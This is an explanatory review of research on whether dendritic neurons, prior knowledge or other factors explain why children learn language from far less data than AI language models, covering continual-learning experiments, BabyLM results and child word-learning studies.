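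The clearest advantage of dendrites was in avoiding overfitting, which happens when a network fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. The ordinary, fully connected networks overfitted more as they grew, while the dendritic networks did not overfit at any size tested. Standard remedies, such as switching off random units during training or stopping training early, helped the ordinary networks less than dendrites did. On letters and digits, the best networks with 16-pixel branches and the best ordinary ones were almost equally accurate, but the loss on new images was 0.56 for the branched networks and 2.09 for the ordinary ones. Loss penalises confident mistakes, so the ordinary networks' wrong predictions were much more confident.

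Chavlis and Poirazi also added random noise to all the clothing pictures. Every network got worse, but the dendritic networks declined more slowly on an efficiency score that combines performance with the number of parameters and passes through the data. A network's score can fall because it trained for longer as well as because it made more errors. The noise was presumably in the training pictures too, so this is better evidence about learning from poor data than about handling conditions that differ from training.

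In a harder test, each batch of training pictures came from a single category, and the whole sequence repeated 50 times. The dendritic networks reached 57% to 60% accuracy, while the ordinary network reached 28%, with large differences between runs. Training on one category evidently interfered less with what the dendritic networks had learned about the others. But every category reappeared on each pass, so no network had to retain anything for long.

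### Fewer parameters, but not fewer examples

None of these tests shows that dendritic networks need less data. Chavlis and Poirazi trained every network on the same 90% of the training pictures and did not test smaller or larger amounts. Their efficiency score divides accuracy by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters times the number of passes through the training pictures. If the two networks whose parameters are counted above both reached 90% accuracy after ten passes, the dendritic one would score 90 and the fully connected one 68, although both had seen the same pictures.

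Networks with dendrites might also learn from less data, because a smaller network has fewer wrong answers to rule out and reducing overfitting usually helps most when examples are scarce. To test this, researchers could train both kinds of network on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pictures and see with how many pictures the dendritic one does better.

The public descriptions blur this distinction. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's abstract for a talk by the same group, *How dendrites empower learning biological and artificial brains*, lists "faster learning" as a benefit along with fewer parameters. A press release from their institute in Crete, FORTH's *Artificial Neural Networks with Dendrites* (2025), presents the design as a solution to AI's high energy use. But in current software, keeping the missing connections at zero takes an extra operation after every training step, which Chavlis and Poirazi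 say increases the arithmetic. Having fewer connections would help more in a brain, where wiring takes up space, or on chips built for sparse networks.

In Kubo's 2026 experiments, branches raised accuracy on Japanese characters but took more passes to do so. The experiments used a learning rule called equilibrium propagation, in which the network first settles into a stable pattern of activity for a picture. The algorithm then nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer, lets the network settle again, and repeats this with a nudge in the opposite direction. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two nudged states, so learning needs no separate backward calculation.

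Dendritic branches made no real difference to accuracy on handwritten digits. On images of clothing, the dendritic network reached 88.5% accuracy, close to the 89.3% of a dendritic network that Kubo trained with a form of backpropagation. On Japanese characters, training the dendritic network with backpropagation instead raised accuracy by another 1.9 points.

Size could explain the gain. Kubo gives no parameter counts, but each cell had eight branches for incoming signals, with about half of the possible inputs on each, so it had about four times as many input connections as an ordinary unit. The dendritic networks also used different learning rates on the harder images. The experiment supports the idea that branches can help a brain-like learning rule, but it did not measure parameter efficiency or sample efficiency.

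### Branches that respond to context

Another line of work used dendrites to reduce forgetting. Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, a study led from the company Numenta, gave each neuron ordinary inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and a separate set of dendritic segments that receive a context signal $\mathbf{c}$. The neuron's output is

$$y = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)\;\sigma\!\big(\max_j \mathbf{u}_j \cdot \mathbf{c}\big)$$

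where $\mathbf{u}_j$ are the weights of segment $j$ and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the ordinary inputs add up to 2. If the best-matching segment responds to the context with 3, the output is 1.9, and if it responds with −3, the output is 0.09. The layer then keeps only its most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. Training changes only the winning neurons and their winning segments, so each context tends to get its own small group of neurons, and learning in one context leaves most of the others alone.

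They tested this on permuted MNIST, a standard benchmark for forgetting. Each task uses the same handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a new way, and the network learns the tasks one after another without returning to any of them. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Training method | Accuracy after 10 tasks | Accuracy after 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dendrites, with task labels during training | 94.6% | 81.4% |
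| Dendrites, without task labels | 94.3% | 76.9% |
| Dendrites with task labels, plus synaptic intelligence | 97.2% | 91.6% |

Synaptic intelligence is a method that makes weights harder to change if they mattered for earlier tasks. It works on ordinary networks too.

The network never received a task label during testing. It compared each image with a stored average image for every task and used the closest average as the context. In the version without labels during training, a statistical test decided whether a new batch of images was different enough to count as a new task. Telling the tasks apart is easier than it sounds, because the edges of digit images are almost always blank and each scrambling moves the blank pixels somewhere else. A nurse switching between wards does not get such a clear signal that the task has changed.

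The method also needed many parameters. Iyer and colleagues gave each neuron one dendritic segment per task. For 100 tasks, the network had 4,096 neurons with 100 segments of 784 weights each, or 321 million dendritic weights, compared with fewer than 6 million ordinary ones. Chavlis and Poirazi identify the very large number of parameters as a weakness of this design.

Dendrites and sparse activity each helped, and together they helped much more than either alone. Adding dendritic segments improved accuracy only slightly, while letting more neurons stay active reduced it sharply, so sparsity seems to have been at least as important as the dendrites.

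Iyer and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks at once, such as opening a drawer and pushing a button. Both the dendritic network and an ordinary one received the task label. After 15 million steps of experience, the dendritic network succeeded 87.5% of the time and the ordinary one 76.6%. An ordinary network with 1.7 million more parameters succeeded 73.1% of the time. The largest gain was on picking up an object and placing it somewhere, where success rose from 17.3% to 47.7%. But the ordinary networks lacked the dendritic network's sparse connections and its limit on how many units could be active, so the comparison can't separate the effect of branches from that of sparsity.

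These learning curves come closer to measuring sample efficiency than the image tests do, because each step is new experience. The dendritic network had lower success rates than the ordinary one early in training but overtook it later. This is some evidence that dendrites reduce interference between tasks, but not that they help a network start learning from less data.

Several later projects kept the gating and simplified the dendrites, or left them out. *Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (2025) uses a small trainable network that selects which units of the main network to switch off for each input. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reduces the dendrite to context-dependent scaling factors on the inputs of a standard layer. *Neuromorphic Online Clustering and Its Application to Spike Sorting* (2025) stays closer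 to the biology and uses active dendrites to group signals as they arrive.

### Whether point neurons forget any more

Iyer and colleagues argue that a larger ordinary network can't substitute for dendrites, since wider and deeper networks still suffered interference. But an ordinary network can have gating without dendrites. Context-dependent gating, a method from Masse and colleagues, switches on a different fixed subset of point neurons for each task. With many tasks, Iyer's dendritic network did better than this gating alone. When both methods also used synaptic intelligence, the gated point neurons did slightly better.

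The gated network received the task label at test time, whereas the dendritic network had to infer the task. So this comparison can't settle the memory claim, which requires testing both kinds of network with the same information about the task.

Elastic weight consolidation is another way to protect old skills without changing the neuron. After each task it estimates how much each weight mattered, and while the network learns the next task it adds a penalty

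$$\lambda \sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^*$ is its value after the previous task, $\Omega_i$ is its estimated importance and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Moving a weight by 0.3 adds a penalty of $0.36\lambda$ if its importance is 4, but only $0.009\lambda$ if its importance is 0.1. New learning therefore mostly uses weights that earlier tasks didn't need.

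*Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (Aryal, 2026) shows how much this kind of penalty can do and how easily biology can get credit for a gain that has another cause. Dendritic nanotubes are thin tubes that join the dendrites of neighbouring neurons. Chang and colleagues identified them in mammalian cortex in 2025. Aryal thought they might carry signals between neurons about which connections to preserve, and built temporary links that let hidden units share their importance estimates. The network had two hidden layers of 256 point neurons and learned 20 permuted-MNIST tasks.

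| Network | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No protection | 32.6% |
| Importance penalty | 79.5% |
| Penalty, with links between units that are active together | 79.9% |
| Penalty, with links between random units | 82.1% |
| Penalty, with importance values partly averaged and no links | 82.2% |

The biologically motivated links made no significant difference, but random links, included as a control, did help. The importance estimates are noisy because they come from limited data, and random links pull them towards their average, a standard statistical correction called shrinkage. Applying shrinkage directly, without any links, worked just as well. Aryal tried four rules that chose links based on the units' activity, and all four did worse than random links.

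Aryal's experiments were small and ran on a laptop, and one set of runs was unfinished. The correction also seemed to lower accuracy on a set of colour photographs, where forgetting was mild. But the study included a control that many biologically inspired proposals lack, a version that kept the statistics without the biology.

Aryal's results also show that a dendritic method could look far better than elastic weight consolidation simply because researchers gave the older method too few examples to estimate each weight's importance. Standard elastic weight consolidation, without the correction, scored 61.7% with 10 examples per task and 83.2% with 1,000. Aryal's figures aren't directly comparable with Iyer's 81.4% on 100 tasks, because Iyer's hidden layers were eight times as wide and had hundreds of millions of extra dendritic weights.

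Replay is a simpler remedy that mixes some stored examples from old tasks into the training for new ones. Neither Iyer and colleagues nor Aryal compared their methods with replay. This is a serious omission, because replay works with ordinary units and is often among the strongest methods for reducing forgetting.

*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) suggests how much revisiting old data can matter. It describes more than 1,130 experiments over 86 days on a sparse, brain-inspired network without dendrites. Whenever the task changed, the network reprocessed images from earlier tasks to refresh its stored record of each category. With this refresh, a version whose hidden weights stayed frozen at random values reached 72% accuracy, matching or beating the version with a brain-inspired learning rule. Without it, accuracy fell to 18.5%. The refresh used images from the test data, so the 72% is probably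 too high, but the learning rule was clearly not what prevented forgetting.

### Nothing yet on language

None of these experiments trained a network on language, so they don't test whether dendrites help explain why people learn language from less data than AI. The closest is probably *Brain-Inspired Recurrent Neural Network Featuring Dendrites for Efficient and Accurate Learning*, a poster by Troullinou, Chavlis and Poirazi (2025) on networks that process their inputs in sequence, but its tasks were classification. Chavlis and Poirazi suggest replacing the fully connected layers of transformers, the design behind today's language models, with dendritic layers, but they did not try it.

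Many language models already use gated units, which multiply one weighted sum by a function of another, much as Iyer's neuron multiplies its ordinary input by its response to context. Those models still need far more text than a child hears. This suggests that gating alone won't let models learn from as little data as people do, though branched trees or separate context signals could still help.

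Training a small language model on as many words as a child hears by the age of three takes little compute, so researchers could test the effect of dendrites directly. They could train a dendritic model and an ordinary one with the same number of parameters on the same text, then repeat the comparison with less text and with more. If dendrites improve sample efficiency, the dendritic model should need fewer words to reach the same performance, and its lead should be largest when text is scarce.

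## Comparisons of children and language models

Researchers train small language models on roughly the number of words a child hears. Some do this for the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that started in 2023, and others to study the speech in particular families. Because the models all consist of ordinary artificial units, comparing them with children can show how far ahead children are, but not whether children's neurons are the reason.

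### How large the data gap is

Frank estimates that an average child hears about 561,000 words a month. He uses recordings of 42 children, in which adults spoke about 1,537 words an hour, and assumes that a child is awake for 12 hours a day. That adds up to about 20 million words by the third birthday, so his figure of 30 to 40 million is an upper bound. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts the input of early childhood at 10 million to 100 million words and the training text of a modern large language model at 1 trillion to 10 trillion.

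The table converts some amounts of text into listening time at Frank's rate.

| Words | Where the amount comes from | Time for an average child to hear it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Models of a single child's home | 5 days |
| 10 million | Smaller BabyLM budget | 18 months |
| 24 million | Frank's own language models | 3½ years |
| 100 million | Larger BabyLM budget | 15 years |
| 1 trillion | Low end for a large language model | 150,000 years |

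The last row exaggerates the difference in sample efficiency, because a model trained on a trillion words learns about law, medicine, computer code and many languages, while a three-year-old does not. A fairer test is to train a model on as much language as a child receives and see whether it reaches the child's level.

The gap continues past early childhood. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). He adds that models still need a lot of data for each new skill after this training. AI companies pay hundreds of specialists to write examples for a single skill, and a model may attempt one practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do it once or twice.

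### Children speed up and models don't

Frank (2026) studied how the value of each additional word changes as a learner gets older. He used checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. The data covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, each with at least three checklists, and came from five collections, three in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese.

Psychologists often describe word learning as filling a bucket. Each time a child hears "spoon", a drop falls into the "spoon" bucket, and the child knows the word once the bucket is full. Frank's model, which he calls an accelerating accumulator, lets the drops get bigger with age. If $P$ is the probability that a child of $t$ months says a particular word, then

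$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta(t) - \delta, \qquad \theta(t) = \xi + \kappa \ln\frac{t}{18} + \ln H$$

Here $\delta$ is the word's difficulty, $\theta$ is the child's ability, $\xi$ is the child's basic efficiency at learning, $H$ is a constant for waking hours in a month, and $\kappa$ is the growth exponent. The odds of saying the word, $P/(1-P)$, grow in proportion to $t^\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 1, every drop counts the same, and a child who has been listening for a third longer has odds a third higher. If $\kappa$ is more than 1, later drops count for more.

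The exponents ranged from 10.6 in one of the English collections to 13.3 in the Norwegian one. Between 18 and 24 months, an exponent of 10.6 multiplies the odds by $(24/18)^{10.6}$, or about 21. Steady accumulation would multiply them by 1.33. For a word that a child has a 5% chance of saying at 18 months, this gives:

| Age | Chance with an exponent of 10.6 | Chance with steady accumulation |
|---|---|---|
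| 18 months | 5% | 5% |
| 21 months | 21% | 6% |
| 24 months | 53% | 7% |
| 30 months | 92% | 8% |

A steady model may compensate for its lack of acceleration by making the words differ more in difficulty. When Frank fitted one, its estimates of the ages at which children learn the words on the checklists ranged from 5 months to 21 years, although the children were at most three years old. The accelerating model also predicted new data better. Among 371 Norwegian children with at least six checklists, including acceleration improved the prediction of the last checklist for 84% to 92% of the children, depending on how many earlier checklists the model was given.

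Frank then measured the same exponent in language models. He used GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, and text from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. To mimic growing up, he trained separate models on 18 amounts of text, from half a million to 24 million words, and repeated the series ten times. For each of 609 words on the checklists, he tracked how quickly the word's surprisal (a measure of how improbable the model rated it) fell as the amount of text increased. The median exponent was 1.16, which is close to steady accumulation. The same method gave exponents between 6 and 10 for the children's data, even before he corrected for the blurring from averaging children together. Four other sets of published results, from several network designs, were much like his.

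A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Some of the loss is unavoidable because language is unpredictable. In Frank's models, the avoidable part shrank in proportion to $D^{-0.32}$, where $D$ is the number of words. Each doubling of the data therefore removed the same share of the avoidable loss, about 20%, whereas children removed a larger share with each doubling.

The result depends on treating two different measurements as equivalent, since a child has to say the word while a model only has to predict it. Saying words takes control of the mouth and tongue, which improves quickly at this age, and Frank acknowledges that the checklists, which also rely on parents' reports, partly measure this. He fitted a statistical model without changing how the children learned, and his paper is a single-author preprint. Counting time from birth might also inflate the exponent, because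 babies spend much of their first year learning the sounds of their language. But if word learning only began at 12 months, steady accumulation would double the odds between 18 and 24 months, far short of multiplying them by 21.

If the acceleration is real, something about the learner or its surroundings must change with age. Frank's main candidates are faster processing and learning to learn. Toddlers who recognise familiar words quickly have more attention left for the rest of the sentence, and those who already know "cup" and "spoon" can work out which object on the table is the whisk. In an earlier simulation by Mitchell and McMurray, however, letting known words help with new ones changed the timing of vocabulary growth but couldn't produce acceleration by itself. Frank thinks parents are unlikely to cause the speed-up by adjusting how much or how simply they speak. In recordings, the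 number of words children heard per hour changed little with age, parents don't usually tune their speech closely to a child's level, and sorting text from easy to hard hasn't helped language models.

If more complex neurons simply got more out of each example, they would raise the basic efficiency $\xi$ and the advantage would be there from the start, so this pattern isn't what one would expect. Neurons could explain the exponent only if they became better at learning between ages one and three. That is possible, since dendrites keep growing after birth, but maturing attention and memory could have the same effect. The memory claim fits somewhat better, since it predicts little advantage at first and more later.

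### What models learn from a child's ration of words

BabyLM limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023), which describes an entry to the first round, traces these limits to an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Much of the official text is transcribed speech, including conversations with children. Most of the rest comes from films, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles.

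A common test is BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it rates the grammatical sentence as more probable, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best models from the first three rounds and related work.

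| Learner | Training words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, a 2023 winner | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 100 million | 86% |
| One adult | | About 90% |
| Adults' combined judgments | | 96% |

GPT-BERT gained only five points from ten times as much text, and Bazin and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere, with much of the learning happening within the first 10 million words. The design of the network mattered more. GPT-BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words as well as by predicting the next one, scored 11 points higher than GPT-2 with the same number of words, though some of that difference may come from its different training text. Both networks use ordinary units, so at least 11 points of the gap between models and adults can close without more complex neurons.

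BLiMP may overstate the models' grasp of grammar because most of the grammar it tests is common in everyday text. Linguists are more interested in rules that children learn despite rarely hearing the sentences that would teach them. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who had only heard short sentences might conclude that the first "is" moves, which produces "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children seem to avoid this mistake. In 2023, Yedetore and colleagues trained models on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, and the models didn't follow the correct rule. In a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-2 scored 65% on a test of such constructions after training on 10 million words. It hardly beat chance at forming questions, even after 50 million words.

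According to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite, children process grammar like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. A model that can't form questions after training on that many words is therefore behind a five-year-old. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) warn against treating such failures as permanent. They note that networks trained to turn statements into questions once learned the wrong rule, and that researchers later got networks to learn the right one from the same data by changing the training objective.

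Models also process more words than their word budgets suggest, because most models in the review went through their text between 3 and 10 times. A model that reads 100 million words ten times has processed a billion, which an average child would take about 150 years to hear. The BabyLM organisers have defended rereading by arguing that people can also return to their memories of language and learn from them again. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers give no evidence for this, and a toddler is unlikely to remember every sentence word for word. In the 2025 round, the organisers limited total reading to 100 million words in the small track and a billion in the others.

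Bazin and colleagues think children and language models learn differently, partly because the kind of text the models read made little consistent difference. GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP after reading 4.3 million words of conversations with children as after reading the same amount of Wikipedia. But in Yang's study, a child-like mixture worked better than Wikipedia. The comparison also assumes that speech aimed at children matters a great deal, and linguists disagree about that. Among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, adults rarely speak directly to small children, who learn the language anyway.

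### What helped over four rounds

The BabyLM competition limits how much text models can train on. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most reliable gains in the first round came from changes to the network's design, the training objective, the preparation of the text and the settings of the training algorithm. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that models that used more computing power did better the next year, even though the word budget was fixed. More computation can therefore make up for some of the gap in data.

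The 2025 round limited computing power by capping how much a model could reread its training text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that new objectives and designs again produced the best models. The most popular idea, putting the text in a sensible order, was less effective. The organisers also added a track in which a larger model could correct what the small one wrote, a little like a parent. Some entries in that track beat the organisers' baseline, but scores were generally higher in the ordinary 100-million-word track. The fourth round, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), added Dutch and Chinese to English, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on one entry.

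Charpentier and colleagues also found that the models had seen too little text to learn reliably in context. In-context learning is a large model's ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. It is the closest thing language models have to a child's ability to learn a word from one or two uses. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits behind it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times what an average three-year-old has heard, or more. So language models do learn to learn, in a sense, but they need far too much text first for this to explain how a child could do it.

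### Judging models by what toddlers say

BLiMP scores are hard to compare with children's abilities because small children can't reliably judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) instead studied how children used "the" and "a" in recorded conversations between 12 mothers and their two- to three-year-olds. Each child had probably heard about 10 to 20 million words.

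One measure tests whether a learner combines the articles freely with nouns or has only memorised phrases such as "the bathroom". The children used both articles with about 25% of their nouns. A speaker who combined them freely would be expected to reach only about 24%, because most nouns come up rarely and tend to favour one article. The other measure tests whether a learner uses the articles appropriately in conversation. If a mother asks her son whether he wants a biscuit, he might then complain that "the biscuit" is broken, switching from "a" to "the" because they both now know which one he means. Vázquez Martínez and Yang counted how often speakers switch when they respond about the same noun, using conversations between adults as the standard.

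They then tested 45 language models on the children's conversations. Wherever a child had said "the" or "a", they gave each model the conversation up to that point and recorded the probability it assigned to each article. No model trained on a comparable amount of text met both standards, but two trained on very large amounts did. Ordinary artificial units can therefore learn this part of English, but in these tests they did not learn it from the amount of language a two-year-old has heard. The comparisons use averages over many sentences, so a model could match the children's overall rate and still choose the wrong article in particular places.

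### Models trained on one child's world

BabyLM's mixture of films, encyclopedias and children's books is very different from what any one child hears. Feng and colleagues used more realistic data from BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained a separate model on the speech from each of 20 English-speaking families, and another on the speech from all 20.

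GPT-2 models trained on speech from a single family scored 55% on average on Zorro, a grammar test with simple vocabulary on which guessing scores 50%. Training on all the families' speech combined raised this to 67%. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, such as which of two events is more plausible, the models did not score above chance, however much family speech they were trained on. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families differed in quality, and varied sentence structure seemed to help. The models' predictions were also no better than simple word counts for estimating when children learn a word.

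The recordings from all 20 families total 2.8 million tokens, which an average child would hear in about five months. A two-year-old has heard far more, so the models scored poorly partly because the recordings cover so little of each child's life.

In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) studied what models learn from small amounts of data. They trained 144 GPT-2 models on 100,000-word samples from 16 children's homes, then tested each model on new speech from its own home and from the others. Every child's models predicted speech from their own home better, by an average of 0.77 bits per word, which means they gave the actual words about 1.7 times as much probability. Some of this advantage remained 6 to 12 months later.

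About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of test words that were missing from a model's training text. Many were probably the names of people, pets and unusual objects in other homes. A much simpler model, which counts sequences of up to five words, found nearly the same pattern of which homes resembled each other. It even predicted new speech better than GPT-2 until the training text reached between 400,000 and 1.6 million words, depending on how carefully Feng and Frank tuned GPT-2. So at this scale, a neural network mostly learns which words tend to go together in a particular house. Mixing in speech from more homes, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, made the models better at predicting the children's speech in general but did not clearly improve their grammar.

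Children also start with the speech of one household, yet they can soon talk to strangers. Feng and Frank suggest that children may have stronger built-in assumptions than GPT-2, and may learn from what they see and from other people's behaviour. Their experiments didn't test either idea.

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested whether sight could help with learning language in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They used 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking time. They took about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from it. Their network learned to give similar internal codes to a frame and an utterance that occurred together, and different codes to ones that didn't. If "ball" often comes up when a ball is in view, the codes for the word and the image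 gradually move closer.

In the test, the network had to match a word to the right one of four frames from the child's videos. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that a network with ordinary units and a general learning method can learn to connect many everyday words to objects from a small sample of one child's life. However, the score fell to about 35% on new pictures of objects against a plain background, which a child would usually have little trouble with. The network also learned mostly nouns for visible things, and the test did not cover grammar.

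### Counting what children see, hear and touch

Vong's experiment is relevant to the most obvious objection to the data gap, that it counts only words. A child also receives years of sight, sound and touch, and a language model receives none of it. Patel estimates that counting all of this would give a person tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Leading models would then have about a thousand times as much data as a person, rather than close to a million times. This estimate depends on how many tokens a second of vision is worth, and there is no agreed way to decide that, partly because much of what a child sees, such as the same kitchen wall every morning, is a lot of raw data with very little information.

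Patel replies that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, even though they miss most of the data from one sense. He concludes that these billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes people smart. He cites no studies, but research on blind children supports part of his case. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in the 1980s that blind children learn words about sight and give them sensible meanings. When told to "look up", a blind three-year-old raised her hands and felt around above her, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back.

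People who are both deaf and blind are a harder test, since they lack the two senses that carry most of this data. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. She began to learn language at six, when a teacher spelled words into her hand, and later earned a university degree and wrote several books. Nearly everything she learned about the world after infancy came through touch, smell, taste and other people's words.

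Keller's case is strong evidence that people can learn language without constant sight and hearing, but it doesn't show that they can learn it without any experience. She saw and heard normally for her first 19 months, and afterwards she could still pick things up, move around and notice how people reacted to her. A language model trained on text has never done any of this. Having some sensory experience might matter a lot even if the amount matters little, particularly if the learner can act and observe the results.

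Training small language models on pictures as well as text hasn't settled the question. No entry to BabyLM's 2024 picture-and-text track beat the organisers' baselines, and models in that track remained hard to train the following year. But entrants mostly used still pictures with captions. Captions are written for people who already know the language, whereas a parent who says "ball" is often looking at the ball, pointing to it or rolling it towards the child.

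Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer words than hearing people and still become fully intelligent. This is less convincing, because a deaf child whose parents sign takes part in conversations all day, and signs should count as words. Many other deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and may have little contact with any language for years. Those who learn their first language late often have lasting difficulty with grammar, so years of normal eyesight apparently can't make up for the missing words.

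## Tests of other explanations: prior knowledge, model size and training goals

Children differ from language models in many ways besides their neurons. They are born with some knowledge and add years of experience. Their brains have many more connections than a language model has parameters, and their goals go well beyond predicting the next word. Any of these differences could let children learn from less data even if their neurons were simple, so neuron complexity only has to explain the part of the gap that the other differences don't.

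### Playing a game without familiar clues

Someone who picks up a new video game already knows a lot about it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by taking it away. They built a browser game where the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible.

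The team then redrew the game to hide particular kinds of clue, while keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
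| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the fourth row, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain-block objects sit among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door, whereas nearly everyone did in the original version. Decoys slowed people even more than plain blocks. Knowing to investigate things that stand out therefore seems to matter more than knowing what a key is for.

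Without any of the visual clues, players took 11 times as long and moved almost at random. Many gave up, and the team had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. The game may therefore have been harder than the 20-minute average suggests.

Dubey and colleagues also had a learning program play a smaller game, with a reward only for finishing and an internal bonus for curiosity. People needed about 3,000 inputs to finish this game, or 6,500 when its pictures were unfamiliar. The program needed about 4 million in both versions, because it had no prior knowledge of the pictures.

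These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap prior knowledge explains. People made about 3,000 inputs a minute, so 20 minutes of the hardest version is about 60,000 inputs, less than a sixtieth of what the program needed on an easier game. It would be wrong to attribute the remaining gap to neurons, because players could still use prior knowledge even in the hardest version: things still fell down, the left arrow still moved the character left, and the players had spent decades watching objects move. The comparison also covers only one learning method, from 2017.

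### Giving a program human concepts

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse and gave human-like concepts to a program. The program, called EMPA, starts out with the idea that a game contains several kinds of object, that some of them move or pursue goals, that one object can push, destroy or pick up another, and that there are ways to win and lose. It has to discover which rules apply in each game. It does this by giving every possible set of rules $\theta$ a probability:

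$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\; p(\theta)$$

Here $s$ is everything that has happened in the game so far and $a$ is the list of actions the program has taken. If its character walks into a blue block and the block moves, EMPA raises the probability of sets of rules in which blue blocks can be pushed and lowers the probability of those in which they are fixed walls. It explores by bringing together kinds of object that it hasn't yet observed in contact, then plans by simulating the game under the rules to which it assigns the highest probability.

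The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They scored learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times more than one who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a neural network that learns games by trial and error, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of those. When EMPA explored randomly instead of purposefully, it failed badly on games that require a chain of steps before any reward.

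Learning theory helps to explain why a learner with a few good concepts needs so much less experience. With ten kinds of object, EMPA's concepts allow more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ different games, but the number of examples in the guarantee given earlier depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 86. About 900 examples are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that examples are independent and successive moments in a game aren't, but people did generally finish these games within 1,000 actions. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the same formula gives about 220 million examples, although networks usually do much better than this worst case.

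EMPA isn't a neural network, so its near-human efficiency can't come from neurons of any kind. However, its designers made the problem much easier in two ways. They gave it a list of the objects and their positions, whereas a program that sees only the picture has to learn what counts as an object. They also had it guess the rules in the language the games were written in, so the right answer was always among its candidates. People learning to cook or drive have no such guarantee. EMPA is good evidence that a machine with the right prior can learn almost as fast as people, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build such a prior for the real world.

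### Where the knowledge could come from

One proposed explanation is that evolution did the equivalent of a language model's training. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel objects that the human genome is too small to hold the result. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each takes two bits because there are four possible letters, so the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte per letter.) Storing a single bit for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much. Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, although some of the rest controls when genes are active.

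This argument rules out a genome that stores trained weights, but not one that stores a few useful assumptions. A genome could easily hold EMPA's concepts, or a rule that the same wiring repeats across the visual field, which resembles the assumption behind convolutional networks.

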